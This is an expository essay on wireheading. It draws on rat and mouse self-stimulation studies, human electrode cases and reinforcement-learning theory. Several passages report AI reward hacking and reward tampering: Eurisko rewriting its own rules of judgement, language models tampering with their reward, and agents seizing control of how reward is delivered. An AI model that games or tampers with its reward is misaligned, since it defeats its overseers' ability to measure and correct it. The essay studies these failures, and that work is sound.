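# Wireheading and Hedonic Addiction as a Game-Theoretic Problem

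## What wireheading is, and in what sense it is a game

Wireheading means triggering one's own reward signal directly, without doing any of the things that the signal normally rewards. Brains ordinarily produce this signal in response to food, sex, company or success, and it makes the behaviour that led to them more likely next time. The word suggests a person or a laboratory rat with a wire in the brain and a switch that sends current to the regions that reinforce behaviour. Researchers in artificial intelligence also use it for programs that raise their own score by interfering with the scoring. In both settings, an agent (anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program) that can do this may end up in a state it would rather not be in, and stay there. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other choices, explains how that can happen.

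### From the laboratory to fiction to machines

Wireheading began in the laboratory. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send current into their own brains. Accounts differ on where the term "wirehead" comes from. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, and Turchin, in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, trace it to those experiments, while other accounts credit the American science-fiction writer Larry Niven.

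Niven's novella appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 as "The Organleggers" and later as "Death by Ecstasy". As SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) retells it, a detective in the year 2123 finds an old friend dead in an armchair, starved and grinning. The friend was a "current" addict, and a device in his skull, a "droud", had stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain for weeks while he did nothing else. Nobody in Niven's future can get a droud without knowing that addiction will follow, so the ordinary current addict has chosen addiction. The detective cannot believe that his friend made that choice, and looks for somebody who forced the device on him. Formal models can address both why a person would knowingly choose such a thing and what changes when somebody else controls the current.

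The earliest machine cases in Yampolskiy's survey come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko searched for interesting discoveries and could rewrite its own rules, including those it used to judge its results. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it idle in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. On another occasion, a rule arose that only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which raised its own rating sharply. Yampolskiy called such examples very rare in 2014, but they no longer are. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) cites work in which language models trained in environments with exploitable loopholes went on to tamper with their own reward.

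Some writers use the word much more broadly. Yampolskiy's loose sense includes counterfeit money, bought grades and paid-for product reviews, because in each case someone seeks the reward directly and skips the productive work. The comparison is useful up to a point, but it leaves out the mechanism that makes the electrode a special case. A student who bribes a teacher corrupts a measurement, but unlike the electrode, the bribe doesn't act directly on the circuitry that makes him repeat what he does.

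### Pleasure, reward and value

Pleasure, reward and value are different things, though discussions of wireheading often conflate them. Pleasure is a feeling. A reward signal is the quantity that a brain or program uses to reinforce behaviour, whether or not anyone feels it. An agent's values are the outcomes it would choose if it thought calmly about its life as a whole.

Pleasure and reward need to be distinguished because a wire could deliver one without the other. *Wireheading*, an encyclopaedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, says that most forms of wireheading proposed so far may only motivate a person to continue, without making the person happy. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, the philosopher David Pearce (2026) relies on the distinction that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues drew between "wanting", the pull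 towards a stimulus, and "liking", the enjoyment of it. Pearce interprets the lever-pressing rat as a case of extreme wanting and calls it "urgently miserable". No one can ask a rat how it feels, and Pearce, who campaigns for the biological abolition of suffering, has a motive to distinguish his own proposals from the rat's condition, but the distinction between wanting and liking does not depend on his campaign. A program's reward is just a number, and Yampolskiy was aware of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain, so as far as anyone knows, reward and pleasure are completely separate in machines.

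An agent's values are harder to pin down, because wireheading may change them. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), the AI researcher Bill Hibbard predicts that if he became a methamphetamine addict, he would stop caring about his health and his wife. He cares about both now, so he judges taking the drug a bad choice, but his later self might see nothing wrong with it. Calling an outcome bad "by his own lights" therefore has a clear meaning only if the phrase refers to the values an agent holds before it gets access to the switch, or would endorse at some distance from it.

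Pearce objects to describing wireheading in animals as a gap between reward and goal. A program's reward can diverge from its goal because a designer chose the goal and then measured it imperfectly. Animals had no such designer, he argues, and feeling good or bad is the organism's own evaluation of its state, so it has no further goal to miss. This is right for somebody who values only how life feels. Such a person would lose nothing by using an electrode that truly delivered pleasure, and Turchin notes that many utilitarian philosophers have written favourably about wireheading. But plenty of people want their friends to exist as well as to seem to exist. Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment, which offers a simulated life more agreeable than the real one, brings out this preference. For these people there is a gap between the signal and their own values, even with no designer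 involved.

### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

The vocabulary for machines comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training a program by reward. At each time step the program is in some *state*, takes an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time, and later reward usually counts for less. The aim is then to maximise the expected value of $R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one; at $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts for about 90 per cent.

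*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy world to show where this can go wrong. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives.

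*Reward hacking* means getting a high measured reward without achieving what the designer meant the reward to measure. If the designer of the grid had carelessly rewarded each arrival of a diamond in the goal area, the agent could keep earning reward by pushing a single diamond in and out forever. The scoring code would run exactly as written, and the fault would be in the scoring rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes such faults from loopholes in the environment, where the scoring rule is reasonable but a bug lets the agent bypass the challenge, though it acknowledges that the two overlap.

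*Reward tampering* is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how its reward is computed or with the inputs to that computation. In the grid world, the agent might edit the scoring program so that rocks count as diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering, which also includes any improper influence on the feedback people use to train or update the scoring program. The agent might instead tamper with the reward function's input by disguising the rocks so that a camera registers them as diamonds.

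In the strict machine sense, wireheading is a form of reward function tampering, in which the agent interferes with the scoring code or its output. Reward tampering is in turn a kind of reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues list the rats with electrodes and human drug use as examples alongside a bug in *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code from within the game. The terms are also used more loosely. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) treats "wireheading" and "reward tampering" as two names for direct manipulation of the reward channel. In that wider sense, reward tampering is the artificial counterpart of what the rats do.

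Africa and Ting (2025) observe in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better task specification, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent does not control its reward and cannot gain control of it. Rewarding the agent for diamonds that stay put would end the trick with the single diamond, but it would not stop an agent that can edit the scorer.

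It can be hard to tell whether a program has tampered with a measurement or changed the thing being measured. Suppose a program's task is to raise air pressure, as recorded by the world's barometers. If it seals each barometer inside a small pressurised dome, it has tampered with the measurement. If it pumps carbon dioxide into the whole atmosphere, it has done something terrible, but the pressure really has risen. If the domes grew until they merged into one that covered the planet, there would be no obvious size at which this stopped being tampering.

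### How an outcome can be bad for everyone and still last

In game theory, a game has *players*, a set of *strategies* for each player, and a *payoff* to each player for every combination of strategies. For example, two people, A and B, might share a remote farm, where each owns a switch like Niven's and must choose between working and pressing it. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first. They measure what each person values on reflection, which may differ greatly from the strength of the signal in the brain.

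| | B works | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A presses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B works, A gets 3 by working and 4 by pressing, since B's labour feeds them both. If B presses, A gets 0 by working to feed them both and 1 by pressing. Pressing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both press and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by working, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

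An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. It is an equilibrium for both farmers to press, because a farmer who goes back to work alone falls from 1 to 0. If both work, either farmer can go from 3 to 4 by pressing, so that is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium is *destructive* if every player prefers another outcome that they could reach together. This one is destructive because both farmers would get 3 instead of 1 if they both worked. An enforceable agreement would help them, but better information or clearer thinking would not, because neither has miscalculated.

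The trap changes if a farmer who presses while the other works gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because of the other's contempt. Both working is now an equilibrium, since neither farmer would give up 3 for 2, but both pressing is still one too. Where the farmers end up depends on where they start. If both start by pressing, they can escape by switching to work at the same time, and neither would then be tempted back. A bad equilibrium therefore needs a different remedy when a good one also exists than when it is the only one, and many disputes about addiction are about which of these situations a person is in.

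### Three games and the claim they test

One of the games in wireheading is played between a person's *temporal selves*, the same person at successive moments. When Hibbard decides about methamphetamine, he is one player, and the addict he might become is another, who would inherit the consequences and make the next choice. The comparison with the two farmers is imperfect because the selves move in turn and next year's self cannot punish this year's. It is also not always useful to call this a game. If all the selves ranked outcomes the same way, a single plan would suit them all and ordinary planning would be enough. The selves conflict when each gives extra weight to its own present, or when the drug or electric current changes what later selves want.

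Wireheading can also be a game among many agents, as on the farm, where one person's withdrawal changes what the others gain by working or withdrawing. Natural selection complicates this game. Brian Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering, points out that organisms that fake their own reward signals put less effort into survival and reproduction, and so tend to leave fewer descendants. That would make wireheading less likely to last in a population, though he is unsure whether selection is the only reason we see so little of it.

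The remaining game has a *principal*, who sets a reward, and an agent, who acts on it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* describes the difficulty as one of communication. People send a large reward to tell an agent that something in the world is satisfactory, and leave it to work out what. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that. It then has a reason to take control of how the reward is sent. This game fits machines much better than brains. Natural selection shaped the human reward signal, but it doesn't make moves or respond to them, so Pearce is right that people have no designer to play against. A human version needs a second player, such as an employer who pays bonuses or a firm that sells the device.

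The claim to test in all three games is that direct access to reward makes the bad equilibrium stable and hard to leave. Stability is a stronger condition than equilibrium. It means that after a small disturbance, such as a day without the switch or one neighbour who gives it up, the players drift back to where they were. There is some reason to expect this, since ordinary rewards take effort and wear off, while Yampolskiy holds that direct stimulation produces no growing tolerance and that the appetite for it seems insatiable. However, an agent that looks ahead in the way Hibbard describes may never touch the switch, and the stability of the bad equilibrium matters little if no agent reaches it.

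No single standard theory covers all this. Economists developed the game between temporal selves mainly to study saving and consumption, and later applied it to addictive drugs. Neuroscientists have studied how reward signals drive learning, and AI researchers have analysed agents that can access their own reward signal, usually with little reference to either field. Combining this work requires inference, and the weakest inference is from drugs to direct stimulation. Economic models of addiction generally assume that past consumption changes the value of the next dose. If Yampolskiy is right about tolerance, part of that assumption fails for an electrode, and a result about cigarettes or heroin may not apply.

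## What animals and people do when they can stimulate their own reward

Rats, mice and a small number of people have had a switch like the one in Niven's story. Some became trapped, but many did not. Their use of it varied with the part of the brain it stimulated, what they had to do or endure to use it, and what else was available.

### Rats at the pedal

Olds came across the effect while using a hand-held button to send brief pulses of current into the brain of a rat as it wandered about an open enclosure. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last pulse. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he then gave pulses only there, and tests in a box with a lever followed. Olds and Milner reported the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). According to SimpleStudy's revision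 notes on the experiment, rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, spent 75 to 92 per cent of the time responding while the lever delivered current and 6 to 21 per cent once it stopped. *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (Bursten and Delgado, 1958) extended the finding to monkeys.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes rats with a pair of silver wires, bare only at the tips, implanted in the brain through a hole in the skull. Stepping on a pedal delivered current for at most half a second, so the rat had to let go and press again to get more. Rats that got no reward still pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay beneath the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. When the current was rewarding, rats pressed at least 200 times in the first hour.

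The rate at which rats pressed for current depended on where the wires ended. It reached 7,000 presses an hour in one part of the midbrain and was often about 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus, a small region involved in hunger and sex. It fell to between 400 and 1,100 at the front of the hypothalamus and to about 200 in the front of the forebrain. Olds placed 76 electrodes in an early attempt to sample the middle and front of the brain at random. Rats worked for current at 36 of these points, avoided it at 11 and showed no clear interest at the other 29. Pressing also depended on the state of the rat's body. At some sites a hungry rat pressed faster than a full one, and at one site a castrated rat pressed only while it had enough testosterone in its blood. The current seems to have acted on ordinary appetites, at least at some sites.

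To measure how badly rats wanted brain stimulation, Olds put a pedal at each end of a box and an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one end, then had to cross the grid for three more. Olds raised the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats put up with much more pain for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without eating did for food. In some cases, Olds judged the drive for stimulation to be at least twice as strong as the hungry rats' drive for food.

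### Why some rats starved

In Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965), rats could earn food only during a short session each day, usually reported as one hour. Another lever delivered brain stimulation during the same session, and some rats pressed it so persistently that they did not eat enough to stay alive. The popular version of this research, in which the rat presses its lever until it dies, leaves out the restricted access to food.

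This is strong evidence that the rats preferred stimulation to food, since they left food within reach while starving. But the preference was fatal only because they could eat for just one hour a day. A rat that spent the whole hour on stimulation could not make up the meal in the other 23. When Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer (1964) gave rats food, water and stimulation around the clock for weeks, the rats kept eating and maintained their weight.

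Olds's rats survived even his longest runs. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Olds wrote that such rats continued for as long as they physically could. The popular story that rats stimulated themselves to death may come partly from drug experiments, in which animals with unlimited access to intravenous stimulants did take them until they died.

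Not every electrode site produced this kind of endurance. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down sharply when Olds moved them from one hour of stimulation a day to 24. One rat pressed 1,000 times whether it had an hour or a whole day. That looks like ordinary satiation, so Yampolskiy's claim that the appetite for direct stimulation seems insatiable fits Olds's hypothalamic rats much better than his forebrain rats.

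### Mice that press through shocks

An electrode excites whatever cells are near its tip, so Olds could not tell which of them made the current rewarding. Optogenetics solves much of this problem by letting researchers give a chosen type of neuron a light-sensitive protein and make those neurons fire with laser light from an optic fibre. Most recent work targets neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger central to reward learning. Addictive drugs all raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, and a mouse with a fibre in the right place can also raise it there by pressing a lever.

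Mice that can stimulate their own dopamine neurons by pressing a lever apparently regulate how much stimulation they take at a time, but they don't become sated as they do with food. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that pressing did not decline with satiation. When they changed the number of presses required for each stimulation, the mice adjusted their speed, as if to keep the rate of stimulation steady. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, also saw signs of regulation. Their mice normally took about 85 stimulations in 45 minutes, but only about 30 after a large injection of cocaine, which had already raised their dopamine.

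Pascoli's team at the University of Geneva tested whether stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to produce compulsion, which they defined as continuing despite punishment. They trained mice for 12 days and measured their normal rate of stimulation for three more. In the next four sessions, every third stimulation came with a half-second foot shock, and a new signal warned the mouse each time. The team classed a mouse as resistant if it gave up less than a fifth of its usual stimulations, and as sensitive if it gave up more than four-fifths. Almost every mouse fell clearly into one group.

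The team repeated the test with cocaine and with sugar. NCCR-Synapsy's *Drugs of abuse*, the Geneva researchers' account of their 2018 experiment, reports the split for a second round of self-stimulation. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (2022) gives further figures for cocaine. Pascoli, Python and colleagues tested the largest group in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (2026).

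| Reward | Kept going through shocks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine stimulation | 23 of 34 (68%) | Pascoli and colleagues (2015) |
| Dopamine stimulation | 60% | NCCR-Synapsy |
| Dopamine stimulation | 52 of 124 (42%) | Pascoli and colleagues (2026) |
| Cocaine | 5 of 22 (23%) | Pascoli and colleagues (2015) |
| Cocaine | 8 of 35 (23%) | *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity* |
| Sugar solution | 0 of 13 | Pascoli and colleagues (2015) |

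The zero result for sugar is weak evidence, because the researchers had chosen a shock just strong enough to stop mice from working for sugar, and these mice had free access to food anyway. The comparison with cocaine is more informative. Direct stimulation produced roughly two to three times as many persistent mice as cocaine did, so rates of drug addiction may understate how often unrestricted wireheading would become compulsive. A plausible biological reason is that cocaine also raises serotonin, another chemical messenger, which seems to work against persistence, while the laser acts on dopamine neurons alone.

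The share of mice that keep stimulating their dopamine neurons despite punishment varies between experiments. The 2026 experiment used a slightly stronger shock than the one in 2015, which may partly explain why fewer mice persisted. In another group from 2015, 14 of 16 carried on in their second run of punished sessions. All these tests were short. In 2015, a mouse could take at most 40 stimulations per session and faced four punished sessions in total, so "compulsive" here means that it accepted some mild shocks over a few days. The tests don't show whether a mouse would keep stimulating itself if doing so ruined its life.

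Before the shocks were introduced, the mice that later persisted despite them had stimulated themselves as often as the others and were willing to work about as hard for a single stimulation. In a separate group, resistant and sensitive mice were equally quick to pull their tails out of hot water, so the resistant ones were not simply numb to pain. The mice did come to differ in one way during training. The laser came on five seconds after the last required press, and mice that would later resist the shocks began to press pointlessly during the wait. Pascoli and colleagues interpret this as impulsiveness that developed with experience, since it was absent in the early sessions.

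The mice that kept pressing despite the shocks had more excitable neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that takes part in decisions. When the researchers reduced this region's activity with a drug that acted only on neurons they had modified, 5 of 16 mice kept pressing, compared with the 14 of 16 mentioned above for the same group without the drug. Pascoli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, traced the persistence to connections from this region to the dorsal striatum, a deeper area involved in habit and action, which were stronger in mice that kept pressing. Strengthening these connections artificially in mice that had stopped made those mice press compulsively, and weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

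A laboratory in China has since found the same split, and its results suggest another possible explanation. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, recorded from the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps to trigger defensive reactions. It responded less to the shock in mice that kept stimulating themselves. Suppressing it made mice that had stopped behave more like the persistent ones, while activating it in persistent mice reduced their self-stimulation. Some mice may therefore persist because the shock alarms them less, even if they are no more attracted to the stimulation than the others. A person like this would want to press the switch no more than anyone else but would be less troubled by the consequences.

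The Geneva mice were almost genetically identical, so inherited differences can explain little of the split. If such similar animals can behave differently with the same lever, the strength of the reward is not enough to predict what each one will do.

### The few human cases

The first human evidence came from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University who began implanting electrodes in psychiatric and neurological patients in the 1950s and gave some of them buttons to press. In 1963 he described a man with epilepsy who could choose among several sites in his own brain. The button the man pressed most often gave him a frustrating sense that he was about to recover a memory, but no great pleasure. This was an early sign that people might want stimulation they do not particularly like.

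Heath's best-known patient is a young man called B-19 in the 1972 reports. He spoke of pleasure, alertness and warmth, stimulated himself up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, and begged to continue whenever the staff took the unit away. His response is hard to interpret. B-19 was seriously depressed, and Heath was trying to change the patient's homosexuality, an aim that would rule out the experiment today. B-19 also described his feelings to the man who controlled the device. We can't tell from a few supervised hours whether he would have neglected the rest of his life for the stimulation, though his protests make that easy to imagine.

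One patient, described by Russell Portenoy and colleagues in 1986, did have the device at home. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, which relays sensory signals, to treat chronic pain, and she found that stimulation also produced erotic feelings. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, ignored her family and stopped washing, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back after a short break.

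Her case comes closer than any rat's to an outcome that was destructive by her own standards, because she could say that she wanted to stop. But she was only one patient, and she was in pain. Each turn of the dial may have brought relief as well as pleasure, and relief alone can keep people returning to a treatment. Her electrode was also not in one of the sites that Olds's rats had worked hardest to stimulate.

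Surgeons have since implanted stimulators in well over a hundred thousand people, mostly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Few reports describe anything like her behaviour. This is only mildly reassuring, since most of these electrodes lie outside the main reward areas and doctors limit how far patients can turn up the current. A case published by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins in 2012 shows how much that limit may matter. A man receiving stimulation of the nucleus accumbens for severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder became euphoric at a high setting. He later asked for more current than his treatment required because he wanted to feel a little happier. His doctors refused, so it is unknown what he would have done if he had controlled the current himself.

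More recent work on the same region mostly aims to reduce craving. In 2025, Ali Rezai and colleagues reported on eight people with severe opioid addiction who received focused ultrasound aimed at the nucleus accumbens. Focused ultrasound can alter activity deep in the brain without surgery. Craving fell afterwards, but the trial had no untreated group for comparison. The patients could not operate the beam themselves, so the trial offers little evidence about wireheading, though it suggests that acting on a reward area can also weaken an addiction.

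No one can estimate what percentage of people would become compulsive, because few have been studied and hardly any of them controlled their own stimulation. The familiar estimate that about one in five users becomes compulsive is for drugs, not direct stimulation. If people resembled the Geneva mice, the share for direct stimulation would be higher, but mice in a box where only one lever did anything are weak evidence about people.

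### When something else is on offer

Most self-stimulation experiments offer an animal little besides the reward, and it may behave differently when it can do something else it likes. In 2007, Magalie Lenoir and colleagues found that 94 per cent of rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to intravenous cocaine when they could have only one. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between heroin or methamphetamine and a minute with another rat. Nearly all chose the other rat, even among rats that had shown signs of addiction.

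These results concern drugs and may not carry over to direct brain stimulation. An injected drug takes time to reach the brain, whereas a sweet taste is immediate, so the delay may explain part of the drug's disadvantage. Stimulation by laser or electrode avoids this delay. The 2026 experiment by Pascoli and colleagues is more relevant here because it tested direct stimulation against food.

The mice first learned that one signal and lever led to a drop of a tasty fat solution and that the other signal and lever led to a burst of laser light on their dopamine neurons. In the choice trials, both levers appeared, and both withdrew as soon as the mouse pressed one. The mice were not short of food. When the stimulation was weak, with two short bursts, most mice did not prefer it to the fat. Of the 68 mice, 27 preferred the fat, 28 had no clear preference and 13 preferred the laser.

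The fat competed much less well against stronger stimulation. When the researchers raised the stimulation from two bursts to thirty in 27 of the mice, 14 switched to the laser, 7 had preferred it all along, and 6 stayed with the fat. Cocaine followed a similar pattern. At a low dose, 15 of 25 mice preferred the fat and the other 10 chose both about equally, while at a higher dose 27 of 49 preferred cocaine. An alternative that protects against mild wireheading may therefore fail against an intense form, and a person who controlled the intensity could raise it.

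Unlike stronger stimulation, long exposure to weak stimulation did not lead mice to prefer the laser. The researchers gave 29 mice at least 500 more trials with the two-burst version over about a month. The laser still raised dopamine as much as before, so the dopamine signal showed no sign of tolerance. Mice without a preference moved slightly towards the fat. This counts against any account in which each use makes the next more attractive, although a month of weak stimulation in limited daily sessions is not a strong test of that idea.

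The risk of punishment also led most mice to give up direct stimulation when they had an alternative. In another group of 27 mice, all preferred the strong stimulation when it carried no punishment. Once it carried a risk of a shock, 18 mice (two-thirds) switched to the fat and 9 kept choosing the stimulation.

The remaining third of the mice still chose the laser over fat despite the shocks, and 86 per cent of them also proved persistent in the separate test where stimulation was the only reward. Pascoli and colleagues put the share of persistent mice that chose the fat over punished stimulation at only 10 to 15 per cent. Mice that had liked a low dose of cocaine as much as the fat, before stimulation was available, were more likely to press through shocks for stimulation later. A good alternative seems to help most with the animals that were already least likely to become compulsive.

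## How a directly triggered reward signal distorts learning

The mice that accepted shocks for stimulation had learned to press their lever much as any animal learns where to find food. This kind of learning normally stops once the reward no longer surprises the animal, but a directly triggered reward signal may prevent it from stopping.

### Learning from surprise

The neuroscientist A. David Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, explains the usual theory with a soda machine. If you pay for one can and get two, you will be more willing to use the machine again, and if you get nothing, you will be less willing. If you get one can, as you expected, you still enjoy the drink, but you have nothing to learn and your willingness stays the same. Learning is driven by the *prediction error*, the gap between the reward you receive and the reward you expected.

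In reinforcement learning, the learner keeps an estimate $V$ of the value of each state, meaning the total reward it expects from there on, with later reward counting for less. Suppose it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives a reward $R$. The prediction error $e$ is

$$e = \gamma\,[R(s') + V(s')] - V(s)$$

and the learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction $\eta$ of the error, called the learning rate:

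$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta e$$

Suppose a lever always delivers a reward of 10, with no later rewards and no discounting. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first press produces an error of 10 and raises the lever's value from 0 to 1. The second produces an error of 9 and raises the value to 1.9. After 50 presses, the value is 9.9 and the error is almost zero. If the lever then began to deliver only 4, the errors would turn negative and the value would fall towards 4, so learned value follows the real reward both up and down.

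The psychologist Leon Kamin found that when rats already knew that one cue predicted an outcome, they learned almost nothing about a second cue added alongside it. This effect, called *blocking*, shows that animals do not learn about a cue merely because it comes just before an outcome. Prediction errors explain blocking easily, because the first cue already predicts the outcome and leaves no surprise for the rat to learn from.

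Dopamine seems to carry this error in the brain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes recordings from macaques in the 1990s. Of the dopamine neurons tested, 55 to 80 per cent fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, less when an expected reward failed to come, and at their usual rate when a reward came as expected. Once a monkey had learned that a cue predicted the reward, the burst of firing came at the cue instead.

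### A surprise that never fades

Cocaine and many other drugs raise dopamine chemically, whatever the user expected. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what this would do to a learner whose errors are carried by dopamine. He added a surge $D$ to the error and assumed that learning could never cancel it:

$$e = \max\{\gamma\,[R(s') + V(s')] - V(s) + D,\; D\}$$

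The first expression in the brackets is the ordinary error plus the surge. The second keeps the error from falling below $D$. Suppose a drug delivers the same reward of 10 as the lever above, plus a surge of 1, again with a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting.

| Times received | Learned value, ordinary reward | Learned value, drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 12.7 |
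| 1,000 | 10.0 | 107.7 |

The value grows without limit because of the floor. Even a dose that is less rewarding than expected produces an error of at least 1, so each dose adds at least 0.1 to the value, and 1,000 doses add at least 100. If the surge merely added 1 to every error, with no floor, the value would stop rising at 11, and the drug would act like a slightly larger reward.

Now suppose the learner can also choose an alternative that is reliably worth 50. At first this is much better than the drug, and the learner will usually choose it. After about 420 doses, however, the drug has the higher learned value, although it still delivers only 10. The learner now favours the worse option while following the same rule that worked well with ordinary rewards. It is not short-sighted, and its present and future selves are not in conflict.

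In Redish's simulations, the surge was only a fortieth of the drug's ordinary reward, yet simulated users became more likely to choose the drug as they gained experience. A large enough alternative reward could still compete, but it had to be larger for an experienced user. As the price rose, drug use fell about half as steeply as consumption of natural rewards.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value grows without limit, because the brain adapts to drugs. He tried a version of his model in which each dose weakened the effect of all rewards and surges by 1 per cent. In the example above, the floor would then guarantee a total gain of only about 10, however long drug use continued. Other rewards would weaken too, so the drug could keep its advantage. His simulated users behaved much as before.

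The model explains relapse less well. If the drug stops coming, each attempt to get it brings less reward than the learner predicted, so the value of seeking it gradually disappears. But animals and people often return to a drug long after they have stopped taking it, and Redish acknowledged that explaining this would require more than his model.

### How the model fared in experiments

Redish predicted that dopamine in a trained animal would rise twice, once at the cue and again when the drug arrived. Researchers have since observed both rises in rats, although Redish notes that they occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. The evidence in humans is less clear, according to *Disordered gambling* (2014), a review of research on behavioural addiction.

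The prediction that every dose adds value has less support. In 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under Redish's model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value because even a small dose causes a dopamine surge, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction.

The model also implies that blocking should not occur with drugs. If the drug always produces a prediction error, an animal should learn about a new cue even when an old cue already predicts the drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking occurred as usual.

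Cocaine may have been a poor choice for the test. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* that cocaine slows the removal of released dopamine and tends to make dopamine neurons fire less. Prediction errors seem to take the form of brief bursts of firing, which nicotine increases, so Jaffe's team repeated the test with nicotine and food, using 134 rats.

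For ten days, some of the rats received their reward, either food or nicotine, together with a light or a tone, while the others received the cue and the reward separately. For four more days, all the rats received the reward with a new cue. The team then let them choose between a lever that switched on the new cue alone and a lever that did nothing. The score was the share of presses on the cue lever, so rats that had learned nothing about the cue should have scored 0.5. For food, the score was 0.69 if the new cue had been the only predictor and 0.59 if an earlier cue had already predicted the reward. This reduction in learning about the new cue is called blocking. For nicotine, the corresponding scores were 0.55 and 0.57.

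This looks like the missing blocking that Redish predicted, but neither nicotine score was reliably above 0.5, and blocking can't show up if the rats barely learn about the new cue anyway. Jaffe and colleagues put more weight on the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. These scored 0.91 for the first cue and 0.74 for the new one, while eight comparable food rats fell from 0.92 to 0.66. Only the drop for food was statistically significant, but a test on seven rats could easily miss a real drop. Redish's 2021 chapter describes the result as normal blocking in most nicotine rats and none in the high responders, but the experiment found no significant blocking in the nicotine group as a whole.

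Direct stimulation should be a cleaner test than any drug, because a laser can make dopamine neurons fire at a chosen moment. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated these neurons in rats. The stimulation led the rats to learn about a cue when blocking would otherwise have prevented it. An animal can therefore learn from an artificial burst of dopamine when nothing surprising has happened, as Redish's model requires.

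It is less clear that the burst teaches the animal to *value* the cue. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), cues paired with dopamine stimulation gained no value of their own, and the rats learned only what the cues led to. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024), Millard, Hoang and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how fast the neurons fire. Natural prediction errors drive them at roughly 10 to 20 pulses a second. Six rats could press a lever for a one-second burst at 20 pulses a second, and five for a burst at 50. One press was enough at first, but the number required rose to an average of ten. As it rose, the rats on the slower stimulation lost interest, though they kept working for sugar pellets. The rats on the faster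 stimulation worked about as hard for it as for the pellets. Yet the slower stimulation was enough to overcome blocking in nine other rats.

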